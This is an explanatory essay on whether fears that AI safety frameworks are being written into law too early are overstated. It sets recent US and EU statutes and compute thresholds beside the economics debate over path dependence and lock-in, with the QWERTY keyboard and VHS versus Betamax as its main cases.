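# Are Fears of Premature Lock-In of AI Safety Frameworks Overstated?

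## What is the fear, and what do the sceptics say?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its most capable models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Other developers followed, and since 2025 laws in Europe and several American states have begun to require them. Some observers fear that lawmakers are locking in an immature template. Sceptics answer that developers constantly revise the template, that harmful lock-in has been rare, and that legislatures can correct their own mistakes.

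### What a framework contains

Most frameworks rest on an if-then promise. The developer describes a level of ability that would make a model dangerous (a capability threshold), tests whether any of its models comes near it, and promises stronger safeguards for any that does. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), compares the twelve frameworks that developers had published by December 2025 and finds nine recurring elements. METR worked with Anthropic on the first of these frameworks.

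| Element | What the developer undertakes to do | Frameworks that have it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protect the learned numbers that make up a model from theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Keep users from misusing a model's dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Hold a model back if dangerous abilities arrive before the safeguards do | 9 |
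| Conditions for halting development | Stop building the model in the same case | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Test hard enough not to underestimate what the model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | Fix when and how often the tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Set up internal and outside oversight | 12 |
| Updates | Revise the framework from time to time | 12 |

The thresholds are more often described in words than in numbers. In the version METR compared, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to give people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI had two levels for each type of risk. A model at "High" needed safeguards before release, while a model at "Critical" also needed them during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

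The frameworks have less in common than a list of nine common elements suggests. Only seven of the twelve developers committed to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it, and without that a model can cross a threshold unnoticed. Cohere's framework deals with malware and illegal discrimination, while most others deal with weapons and with AI that automates AI research. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a comparison by the Oxford AI Governance Institute, which similarly found that the frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but differ in their terms and in how specific they are.

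### From company policy to statute

The outline spread quickly. METR published a general proposal for such policies in the same month as Anthropic's policy. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and developers, to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed S.B. 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois had approved S.B. 315 by June 2026. Signatories to the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act are asked to do much the same.

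Codification turns a voluntary practice into a duty set by statute, regulation, official code or technical standard. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine bills, codes and voluntary proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS, found four duties in all of them: to have a framework, to publish it, to assess risks and to mitigate them. It also found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

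### Path dependence and lock-in

Furniture regulation illustrates the other two terms, path dependence and lock-in. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, recall that California once adopted a flammability rule for furniture that became in effect a national standard. Flame-retardant and possibly toxic chemicals spread with it, and people understood the harm to health only later. Path dependence means that a present outcome, good or bad, depends on earlier events or choices, as the contents of a sofa in Ohio came to depend on an old decision in California. Lock-in is a narrower condition in which an arrangement persists because leaving it would take too much money or effort, even if people know of a better one. The sofa would be an example of lock-in if manufacturers and regulators had learned of the harm and kept the chemicals anyway, because new tests, new suppliers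 and a new rule were too much trouble.

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses a stricter definition of lock-in, as a past choice that puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. Hardly any law could meet that definition, since a legislature can always repeal one, so the difficulty of leaving a framework is the more useful measure here. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a looser claim, counting the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic among the "foundational imprints" of AI, meaning early choices that leave durable traces in later models. This is only a claim of path dependence, and such traces may be harmless.

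### The fear as a chain

The strongest version of the fear is that developers and governments will copy an early template because it is the only one available, and legislatures will write it into law. Companies would then hire compliance staff, auditors would build a business on checking the documents, and both would have an interest in keeping the rules unchanged. The template would stay in force even after evidence showed that it measures the wrong thing.

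No author named here sets out the whole chain, and those who supply its links disagree about nearly everything else. Dickinson and Frazier, two legal scholars, give the fullest account of the later links. They argue that statutes are "sticky" because a new one reorients business models and "spawns compliance regimes that develop their own constituencies", after which inertia keeps even a badly designed law in place. They compare writing durable, technology-specific statutes for AI to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". A large market can also export its rule, as the sofa example showed. And where a government cannot judge the documents it demands, it accumulates paperwork without gaining understanding. Their example is the environmental impact statement in US federal law, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million on average. The Government Accountability Office found little information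 on the costs and benefits of these statements.

The forum post *responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* comes from the opposite direction, arguing that the frameworks are too weak. It was written around the time of the UK's 2023 AI summit, when developers had begun promoting their policies to governments. It objects that the frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, whereas a nuclear regulator would limit the probability of an accident, and that they have no systematic procedure for finding risks nobody has thought of. The post predicts that policymakers will adopt the weak version because it seems to involve no trade-off between capability and safety, and it warns against "locking in regulation a bad framework". It responds to the defence that this is only version one by asking for evidence of any industry that raised its ambitions substantially within five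 years, since aviation took decades and repeated crashes to do so.

One side fears that law will preserve too much regulation, and the other fears that it will preserve too little. Both fears rely on the same mechanism, which doesn't depend on which side is right about AI.

Milder versions of the worry are common. An article in the National Law Review lists among the unknowns of AI policy how early rules will "inadvertently lock in current technological paradigms". Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, warn in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that specific rules "can quickly become outdated" and encourage box-ticking. One type of rule may already be outdated. Several laws and bills use a training-compute trigger, which applies the law to a model based on the number of operations used to train it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that developers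 had begun to get better results by letting models compute for longer when they answer, which a count of training operations misses. Dickinson and Frazier add that ordinary models will eventually pass a threshold meant for the very largest.

According to CSIS, the copying and the codification have already happened, at least in outline. The growth of an audit business has barely begun. Illinois made outside evaluation mandatory, but the drafters of S.B. 53 added a similar requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final text, and RAISE lost its own version before it was signed. The last link in the chain does the damage, and nobody can have observed it yet in American frontier AI statutes, because the oldest dates from September 2025. Evidence on it has to come from other fields.

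### Three sceptical claims

The sceptical case consists of three separate claims, and one may be true while the others fail.

Frameworks change often. All twelve in METR's comparison include a commitment to update, and by the end of 2025 Google DeepMind was on version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic on 2.2 and OpenAI on 2. But version numbers don't show whether the important parts changed, or whether the promises became stronger or weaker.

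The sceptics' claim that harmful lock-in is rare comes from economics, above all from Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. They sorted path dependence into three degrees and argued that the kind that is both harmful and avoidable seldom occurs. They had mostly markets in mind, where choices are not written into law.

Some sceptics argue that legislatures correct their own mistakes. Salib (2025) comes closest to making this argument in full, in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, which defends RAISE against critics including Frazier. Salib holds that most objections to the bill, such as vague terms and a badly resourced enforcer, would apply to any law, and that Congress could preempt bad state laws if they proliferated. A commenter under the forum post goes further, arguing that enacting the frameworks now would make better rules easier to pass later, since AI's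 growing economic importance will keep creating opportunities to legislate.

But Salib's remedy, preemption, removes a state rule without supplying a better one, and he thought Congress very unlikely to pass any AI safety law soon. That may reassure someone who fears too much regulation, but it doesn't address the fear of a weak template.

One counterclaim is that codified rules change more slowly than voluntary ones. A company can revise its framework by its own decision, while changing a statute requires a majority and a signature, so frequent company revisions do not show that laws can be updated as easily. Proposals for reform assume this difference. *Radical Optionality* calls for regulatory definitions that governments can update "more rapidly and reliably", and Schuett and colleagues propose that regulators begin with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and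 add specific rules as the practice matures.

S.B. 53 partly follows that advice. It requires developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds but sets none itself, so a company can improve a threshold without new legislation. The EU's Code is more specific. It calls for measurable tiers defined by a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. But both texts assume that capability thresholds are the right instrument, even though the Code lets developers add estimates of risk. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* disputes that assumption, which a company cannot remove by revising its thresholds.

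### The same idea as a reason to act early

Path dependence can also be an argument for acting early. When Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, he commissioned a study from a group of academics. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) delivered it in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They write that early choices of design and governance "can create enduring path dependencies", and conclude that policymakers should build safety in while the choices are still open.

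Their main example is the internet, whose designers wrote the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were documenting computer crime by 1976, and in 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The authorities prosecuted the student but did not change the architecture. The report argues that the flaws had "effectively become locked in" by the time a 2002 study described how many commercial and public parties had a stake in the network. The harm came from leaving an early design in place, and a regulator who waited for more evidence would have made it worse.

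The case works well for technical design but less well for legislation, because it contains no early statute that went right or wrong. Another of the report's cases fits the fear better, because an early statute that industry had approved helped to keep out stronger rules. The first federal rule on cigarettes, in 1966, required a single line on the packet saying that smoking may be hazardous. Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, and weaker federal regulation then preempted more assertive efforts by the states. Bommasani and colleagues seem alert to this danger, since they ask for mechanisms to adapt legal thresholds over time, including replacing the metric itself.

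They also warn that the opportunity to legislate may not last, which puts them at odds with the hopeful commenter. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, describes a different, political harm from haste. He thinks the early push for binding rules achieved little and left behind an organised opposition, and that safety advocates would have done better to build institutions such as the government AI safety institutes first. He grants that his case is weaker if AI's dangers arrive in sudden jumps, without large warnings beforehand.

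### What would count as evidence

Strong evidence for the fear would be a requirement that regulators or developers themselves consider worse than a known alternative, but keep because of the cost of redoing the filings, audits and contracts built around it. Compliance firms lobbying against a simplification would support the third link. The best evidence for the sceptics would be an amendment to a law already in force, made in response to something learned about its effects and before the models had changed again.

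Much of what looks like evidence neither supports nor refutes the fear of lock-in. Changes to a bill before it passes show ordinary bargaining. A legislature that postpones a duty has shown that it can act quickly, though it may have done so only because companies asked for time. A developer that deletes a commitment shows that the text was not locked in, but that hardly reassures anyone who already thought the commitment too weak. A clause that stays the same for years may have stayed because it works. To establish lock-in, someone has to name the better clause and show that the expense or difficulty of switching kept it from being adopted.

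## When does economics count lock-in as a real loss?

An arrangement that persists because leaving it is costly can still be worth keeping. If retraining every typist would cost more than faster typing would earn, it makes sense to keep the old keyboard. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how to tell such cases from real losses, and most of their examples are technologies that competed in markets.

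### The keyboard and the payoff table

The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. According to Arthur (1983) in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the inventor Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that his keys kept jamming. He rearranged them so that in most words the typing bars came up from different directions, and the top row began with QWERTY. Remington's sewing-machine factory made about a thousand of these machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it. August Dvorak's rival layout of the 1930s, reportedly 35% faster, never caught on.

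Paul David, an economic historian, brought the story of the QWERTY keyboard to economists in 1985. He argued that nobody trains on Dvorak keyboards because the machines are hard to find, and the machines are hard to find because nobody trains on them. He concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system", a line Liebowitz and Margolis quoted in their 1995 paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. David also repeated a claim that retraining a typist would pay for itself within ten days, which, if true, meant that offices everywhere were passing up an easy gain.

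Brian Arthur supplied a general mechanism, increasing returns, in which each new user makes a technology more valuable to the next. This may happen because experience improves the product or because users benefit from being compatible with each other. His 1989 article on the subject has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*. Arthur's article includes a small table of what a new adopter gains from each of two technologies. In the version below, row A follows Liebowitz and Margolis's description. Row B is a straight line through the two points they report, a payoff of 4 for the first adopter and a payoff equal to A's after thirty adopters.

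| People who have already adopted the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to the next adopter of A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Payoff to the next adopter of B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 | 34 |

The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and takes A. The eleventh compares 11 with 4, because B still has no users. After a hundred people have chosen A, the next one gets 20 from A and would get only 4 from B, although B would by then be paying 34 if the first hundred had chosen it. Every one of them chose correctly for himself. But the first hundred adopters of A receive 1,450 between them, whereas B would have given them 1,750. (Liebowitz and Margolis put B's total at 2,090, which leaves the ranking the same.)

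Correcting the outcome also becomes more expensive with time. At the start, paying 6 to each of the first ten adopters of B and 3 to each of the next ten would match what A offers. B needs no help after that, so the total cost is 90. Once a hundred people use A, a newcomer gives up 20 by choosing B, and getting B established would cost 510.

In this table A wins no matter who arrives first, so accidents play no part. Arthur's model of accidents, already in the 1983 paper, has two groups of equal size whose members arrive in random order. One group prefers A and the other B. For someone in the first group, A pays *a* + *rn*<sub>A</sub> and B pays *b* + *rn*<sub>B</sub>, where *a* is larger than *b*, *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of people who already use each technology, and *r* is the amount each of those users adds to the payoff. This person chooses B when its lead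 in users exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. If the preference for A is worth 6 and each earlier user adds 1, that happens when B is more than six users ahead. Likewise, someone in the second group chooses A when its lead is large enough.

As long as the lead is small, each buyer chooses the technology they prefer, and the lead moves up and down like a running count of heads minus tails in coin tosses. Sooner or later, a chance run of buyers from one group carries the lead past a threshold. From then on, both groups choose the leading technology, so the lead only grows. Someone who knew everybody's tastes and both payoff formulas could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

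Arthur acknowledged that his model makes simplifying assumptions. Adopters have to choose when their old machine wears out, so they cannot wait. Their payoff depends only on earlier choices, so they have no reason to guess what others will do later. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody sets its price or promotes it. Arthur thought it likely that if adopters did guess about the future, the market would usually tip toward one technology more readily. Liebowitz and Margolis thought that relaxing these assumptions would usually allow the better technology to win.

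### Three degrees of path dependence

Their 1995 paper begins by separating three claims that they thought other economists had treated as one. They illustrate all three with the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Sony's Beta, which VHS won. They did not believe that Beta was better, so the illustrations are partly hypothetical.

First-degree path dependence means that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Suppose VHS and Betamax were equally good. People wanted to swap tapes and rent films, so one format was bound to take over, and by chance it was VHS. Comparing the formats' efficiency would not have helped anyone predict the winner, but nobody was worse off because VHS won.

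Second-degree path dependence means a choice turns out badly, though nobody could have known this at the time. Suppose Beta later proved capable of better pictures and longer recordings than any early buyer could have foreseen. People may regret choosing VHS, and switching may be expensive, but they made the best decision they could with what they knew.

In third-degree path dependence, people end up with the worse option even though a better one was known and feasible. VHS would be an example if most early buyers preferred Beta but did not know that the others did too, so that a slim lead for VHS grew into dominance. It would also be an example if everyone now understood that the benefits of switching to Beta would exceed the costs, but the market still did not switch.

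Only the third-degree claim implies an avoidable error. The second-degree mistake was unavoidable because a central planner with the same information would have made it too. More formally, a choice is a third-degree error if people know, when they choose, of an alternative with a larger net benefit to society, after discounting future costs and benefits to the present.

The phrase "known and feasible" depends on the remediability test, which Liebowitz and Margolis take from the economist Oliver Williamson. Anyone who claims that a market has failed must name a specific alternative and show that its benefits exceed all the costs of getting there, including the costs of negotiating the change and administering the policy. If the benefits don't exceed the costs, the existing arrangement counts as efficient, however poor it looks beside an ideal one.

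Arthur's numbers illustrate how demanding this test is. Suppose a hundred people have already taken A and each payoff keeps rising at its own existing rate. The next hundred newcomers would receive a total of 2,450 if they continued with A and only 1,750 if they started again with B. Starting again gives a higher total only if more than 170 people are still to come, even before counting the cost of organising the switch. With 150 to come, staying with A counts as efficient under the test, although B would have been far better from the beginning.

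The original choice of A might still be a third-degree error if somebody knew the payoffs at the time and could have acted on that knowledge. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, grant that such a missed opportunity matters for whether the market failed. They think it is irrelevant to policy because nobody can go back and take it.

Much of what people ordinarily call lock-in therefore does not count as a loss under this scheme. When experience reveals a better arrangement but the cost of changing institutions rules it out, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) call the situation second-degree path dependence. A firm that keeps an old machine because running it costs less than buying and running a new one is only a first-degree case. Mark Roe's similar 1996 classification, which they mention, includes a category for highly inefficient outcomes that people cannot correct. Liebowitz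 and Margolis would ask what prevents correction and include the cost of overcoming that obstacle in the calculation.

### Why avoidable errors should be rare in markets

They base their argument that avoidable errors are rare on who knows what. If nobody knows that B will be better in the long run, choosing A is at most a second-degree mistake. If everybody knows it, and knows that more than thirty people will adopt, then buyers of a shared standard can all expect B to win and choose it at once. An avoidable error therefore requires ordinary buyers to see only the immediate payoff, while somebody else knows that B is better and fails to make money from knowing it.

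Liebowitz and Margolis think this last condition is unlikely, because a person who owns the better option can pay people to try it. They imagine firms choosing between two towns, where each firm benefits from having others nearby, so none wants to arrive first. A landowner in the better town can offer the first arrivals cheap leases or a subsidy, and recover the money from the rents of those who come later. The landowner in the worse town can bid too, but has less to gain and so will lose. In the table above, if no one bids for A, the owner of B has to spend only 90 to start a process that leaves the first hundred adopters 300 better off than they would be with A. Patents and copyright do for the owners of technologies what land ownership does for the landowners in this example.

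The point about foresight is weaker than the point about ownership. As Liebowitz and Margolis say, choosing B is the best reply when everyone expects everyone else to choose B. But the same is true of A, even if every buyer knows the whole table, because a buyer who knows the payoffs still doesn't know what other buyers will do. Somebody has to shift expectations, so the argument again depends on an owner with money to spend. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that free riders and people who hold out for a better price may get in the way, but they answer that the owner of the better option can be clumsier than a rival and still win.

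Liebowitz and Margolis also accept that avoidable errors are possible in theory. In a model by Robin Cowan, people choose between technologies whose merits are uncertain. Each trial improves the technology and reveals something about how good it is, so users tend to settle on whatever they tried early and stop experimenting. A planner who valued the information for its benefit to everyone would have kept the alternatives going for longer. Liebowitz and Margolis classify this as third-degree path dependence. The person who experiments bears the cost while others share the lesson, and it is hard to see who would pay for the experiment unless somebody owns the technology.

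Their main evidence is the history of the video recorder. Sony started selling Betamax in 1975, with a paperback-sized cassette that recorded for one hour. The makers of VHS chose a larger cassette, which could always hold more tape. When Sony reached two hours, VHS went to four, and in 1977 the American company RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine for $1,000. Sony had had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, yet VHS was outselling Beta there within months, and by more than two to one by mid-1979. Beta's share of world sales had fallen to 12% by 1983. Beta's picture was not clearly better either. *Consumer Reports* found VHS superior in two reviews, Beta superior in one, and no difference in a fourth.

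A format with an early lead lost to one that buyers liked better, which is the opposite of the usual story. The case is good evidence that a market can switch standards while a technology is young and large companies back both sides. It is much weaker evidence about a standard that nobody owns, or one that has been in use for fifty years.

### What was wrong with the QWERTY evidence

The keyboard seemed to be a harder case for the sceptics, because David had claimed that a better layout was available and that switching to it paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that the ten-day figure makes this a third-degree claim about the present, because it implies that offices are turning down a profit by staying with QWERTY, rather than staying because switching is too expensive.

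*The Fable of the Keys* (1990) re-examined the tests behind claims that Dvorak's keyboard layout was better than the standard one. The favourable results came largely from a wartime US Navy experiment that Dvorak himself reportedly helped to run, and its groups of typists were not properly comparable. A 1956 government test by Earle Strong found that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout did not pay. The article concluded that the keyboard's history did not support the claim of harmful lock-in. In 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis, who wrote it, complained that theorists were still using the keyboard as their standard example.

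David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, reproduces a challenge from the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, who asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to install a better keyboard. Such a company could retrain its whole staff without waiting for anyone else. If employers really recovered the cost in ten days, at least some large ones should have done it.

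### David's reply

David answered that his critics had mistaken the subject. He defined a process as path dependent if the range of outcomes it can finally settle into depends on its own history. In the abstract of *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997), he wrote that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. He also used "lock-in" neutrally, to mean a stable position that a system will not leave without a push from outside.

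David's objections to the remediability test are more damaging, and he makes them most fully in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000). The strict definition requires everyone involved to know that a change would leave a surplus after all costs, enough to compensate any losers. David argues that rational people would already have made such a change, so these cases will be "as scarce as hens' teeth". In his view, the critics have defined serious lock-in so that it can hardly exist, and then reported that they cannot find any.

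In the 1999 paper he accuses McCloskey of the same circularity, because inferring that there is no market failure when no company has acted assumes that markets correct their failures. What is profitable for one company, given what everyone else is doing, may also differ from what would be profitable if they all moved together. This is a fair objection to using her challenge as a general test. But it doesn't answer her challenge to the ten-day claim, which concerned a gain that a large employer could have made by itself.

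David next objects that Liebowitz and Margolis left out Williamson's distinction between remedies that private parties arrange among themselves and remedies that a government imposes. A government might be able to fix an outcome even if the market cannot. Their written definition can answer this objection, since it counts any policy whose benefits exceed its full cost. But nearly all their reasons for expecting avoidable errors to be rare rely on somebody making a profit, so those reasons give little comfort where the gain from switching is large but spread so widely that no private party can collect it.

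He also thinks the test measures costs from the wrong date. People usually patch a bad choice as it gets worse, and each patch may be cheaper than starting again, so the existing system passes the test at every stage. But the money spent on patches is part of the cost of the original choice. David's example is the millennium bug, the failure of older software to handle dates after 1999, which he expected to cost $300 billion to repair. McCloskey thought this was a small sum relative to the world economy. David replied that it was about as much as all foreign direct investment in emerging markets over the previous decade.

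Liebowitz and Margolis could call much of this second-degree path dependence, and David's own history supports them. He describes the pioneers as sensible people pursuing a profit who did not foresee what others would build on their work, and he says explicitly that they should not be blamed for that. Remington's engineers did not imagine touch-typing manuals, and neither side in the video contest anticipated how important rental films would become. The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests.

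Liebowitz and Margolis treat an unforeseeable mistake as ordinary bad luck, but David thinks it matters in practice, because an adviser may know that information is coming without knowing what it will be. When a choice will be hard to reverse, he argues, it can be worth keeping alternatives open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, and spending money on learning more before committing. He admits that people go without the benefits of a decision in the meantime, and that the right moment to decide depends on how fast knowledge is improving. He rejects the idea that governments should pick the winning technology. Arthur had similar doubts, because a small subsidy to a lagging technology does nothing, while a large one may simply drive out its rival.

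### What the exchange settled

The sceptics won the argument over the keyboard evidence. David declined to debate the tests, called QWERTY a manifestly minor illustration, and suggested looking at nuclear reactors or pesticide-intensive farming instead. In *Paul David on Path Dependence*, Klein (2007), himself a sceptic, found David's later answer "surprisingly weak and tentative". By then David (2005) was separating path dependence in general from what he called "QWERTY-effects", cases where a decentralised market fails and gets stuck with an inefficient result.

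Both sides now accept that an early accident, followed by long persistence, does not establish a loss. Eventual change does not rule out a loss either, since people may have been stuck with a costly arrangement for decades before it gave way. David mentions the American telephone industry, where microwave transmission undermined the old system of regulation from the 1950s onwards and eventually helped bring about the break-up of AT&T.

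It is still unclear how often avoidable errors happen, partly because the two sides disagree about who has the burden of proof. Liebowitz and Margolis wrote in 1995 that nobody had convincingly documented a market that persisted in a remediable error. David holds that when a technology becomes more valuable with each user, economic theory gives no reason to presume that the market chose the best one, and that those who think it did should prove it. Proving either position requires estimating how a technology that nobody developed would have turned out, and neither side did that for a whole industry.

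The sceptics Liebowitz and Margolis found no empirical support for claims of harmful lock-in in private markets. But they added that less is known outside those markets, where a statute, for instance, has no owner who could profit from replacing it.

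## Does the economists' test carry over to AI safety law?

The remediability test also works for statutes, but the expectation that avoidable errors will be rare applies to them less easily. Liebowitz and Margolis accept this limit at the end of their 1998 encyclopedia entry.

Liebowitz and Margolis begin with extreme conditions under which they think bad arrangements could last a long time. For much of history people had no say in who governed them, and slavery was never a voluntary exchange. The subjects of a despot might gladly pay for better institutions, but they can't write an enforceable contract to buy him off.

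Ordinary legislation is somewhere between despotism and a market. Legislators supply rules and constituents demand them, but someone with a better rule cannot get rich by selling it, and votes do not convert neatly into money. In judge-made law, a litigant with a new legal theory may partly act as an entrepreneur. Even so, Liebowitz and Margolis are "less sanguine" about law that builds on earlier law, because it cannot switch to a new arrangement as a market can.

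Their evidence on the other side comes from Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein, who studied how American states adopted statutes for limited liability companies. The statutes tended strongly towards uniformity, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one, which is mildly reassuring about early templates. Company law is a favourable case, though, because founders can often register in the state with the better statute, and states with poor statutes lose their business. AI developers can't be allowed to choose their law in the same way, because a safety law has to bind developers who might prefer to avoid it.

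### Why politics corrects itself less easily

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Pierson (2000) makes the fullest argument that politics is different. He grants that Liebowitz and Margolis have a good case about firms choosing technologies, but argues that we can learn little from it about institutions.

Brian Arthur named four conditions that help an early lead reinforce itself: high set-up costs, learning through use, gains from doing what others do, and the expectation that others will join in. Pierson, following the economic historian Douglass North, argues that institutions commonly meet all four. A safety law could too. A company pays once to set up its compliance process, its staff learn the forms, neighbouring states gain from using the same definitions, and everyone prepares for the version they expect to spread.

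Markets have these features too, but Pierson thinks politics has weaker ways of getting out of a bad position. Markets have price signals, for example, so a company with a poor product sees its sales fall. A legislature gets no signal that clear about a poor statute, because many things affect the outcome, often after a long delay, and people tend to filter out evidence that conflicts with their beliefs. A law against rare catastrophes is especially hard to judge, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the law worked or everyone was lucky.

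Competition is weaker too, because no rival institution is ready to take over the customers of a badly run one. Politicians also have short time horizons, and switching to a better rule usually has drawbacks now and benefits later, when somebody else is in office. In 1981, an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security. Stockman replied that he had no interest in spending political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

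Finally, political actors often make their rules hard to undo on purpose, because they expect their opponents to take power one day and want their policies to survive. Pierson quotes the political scientist Terry Moe, who observed that designers "purposely create structures that even they cannot control". Sometimes they do this to make a promise credible, as when a monarch accepts parliamentary control of taxation so that people will feel safe investing. The drawback is that it adds veto points, which are stages at which somebody can block a change. Pierson's examples include the EU's unanimity requirements and the supermajorities needed to amend the US Constitution.

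This argument is mainly theoretical, and its evidence shows persistence more than harm. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled a large share of the population, usually more than 1%. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades, but they may have lasted because their members liked them.

Pierson also concedes that ordinary policies are easier to change than constitutions, and that governments can sometimes do what markets cannot. The British government moved the country towards metric units by making everybody switch together, which no single shopkeeper could have arranged. He calls this a modest example, because the main difficulty was coordination and switching costs were fairly low. So his argument does not imply that every statute will be hard to change. It gives more reason to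 worry about a rule that is expensive to abandon than about one that an official can change by announcing a new number.

### Does the test excuse whatever politics produces?

Pierson accepts Oliver Williamson's remediability test as a standard for policy, since advice that nobody can act on is of little use. But he rejects it as a guide to what matters in history, because a choice may shape a country for a century even if nobody at the time could have chosen better.

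The test is hard to apply to law because it is unclear which costs of switching to count. Suppose a reform would save the public $20 million, but an industry's lobbying would raise the cost of passing it to $21 million. If that $21 million counts as a cost of switching, the old law passes the test. *The importance of defining the feasible set* gives a similar example, in which a dairy lobby might defend milk price supports by calling their abolition too utopian.

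Boettke, Coyne and Leeson (2007), in *Saving government failure theory from itself*, call this way of thinking the Panglossian fallacy, after the Voltaire character who believes he lives in the best of all possible worlds. Their main target is the economist George Stigler, who argued that an existing policy must be the cheapest available, or a cheaper one would have replaced it. On that view, even sugar subsidies are efficient because they have survived.

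Boettke and colleagues answer by distinguishing political efficiency from economic efficiency. A policy is politically efficient if it holds a winning coalition together, even if it wastes a great deal of money. They also doubt that officials would find out about the waste, because nobody sells public rules and so nobody learns what people would pay for better ones. Donald Wittman had argued that competition for office disciplines politicians much as competition for customers disciplines firms. Boettke and colleagues reply that voters choose seldom and choose whole bundles of policies. Voters can't, for example, choose the compute threshold in an AI safety law separately from policies on taxes and schools.

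Boettke and colleagues defend free markets and have protectionist laws in mind, but their distinction applies equally to a weak safety law that suits the companies it covers. A sensible version of the test would count the real resources that a change would use up, such as new filings, retraining and enforcement, and leave out the strength of the opposition. Opposition affects whether the change can pass, which matters a great deal to a campaigner, but it doesn't affect whether the existing rule is a good one.

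### What lawmakers chose

The training-compute trigger is a good rule to test because it is specific and critics have proposed a definite alternative. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, which EU negotiators agreed on in December 2023, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* explains that a model can also be classified this way if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it does.

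In the United States the usual figure is ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce could define a better threshold. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but by then California's S.B. 1047 had used the same number, and S.B. 53 used it again in 2025. The stopgap has therefore remained in use without the order that introduced it. This is a simple form of path dependence, but it doesn't show whether the figure does any harm.

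Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that most supporters of S.B. 1047 treated this threshold as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. They add that laws routinely use proxies, so using one is not in itself a reason to object.

California's S.B. 53 already combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Developers must write a framework only if they have trained a model above the compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

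### What weakened the trigger

When governments first adopted compute thresholds, the common view was that about 99% of the computing used to train a model went into pretraining, the stage at which it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. More pretraining reliably produced better models, so the number of operations used in training was a fair guide to how capable a model would be.

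In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. This approach weakened the trigger in two ways. First, the later stages of training, known as post-training, took up a larger share of the work, reaching 10 to 20% by mid-2025 according to industry estimates reported by Ball and Ramakrishnan. Second, o1 did better when it had more time to think, so part of its ability came from inference, the computing a model does when somebody uses it.

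The growth of post-training matters most for models near the compute threshold. A model that used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in pretraining would total about 9.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> if post-training made up 1% of the total, which is under the American threshold, but 11.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> if it made up 20%, which is over. A law can deal with this by counting both stages, and S.B. 53 does count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

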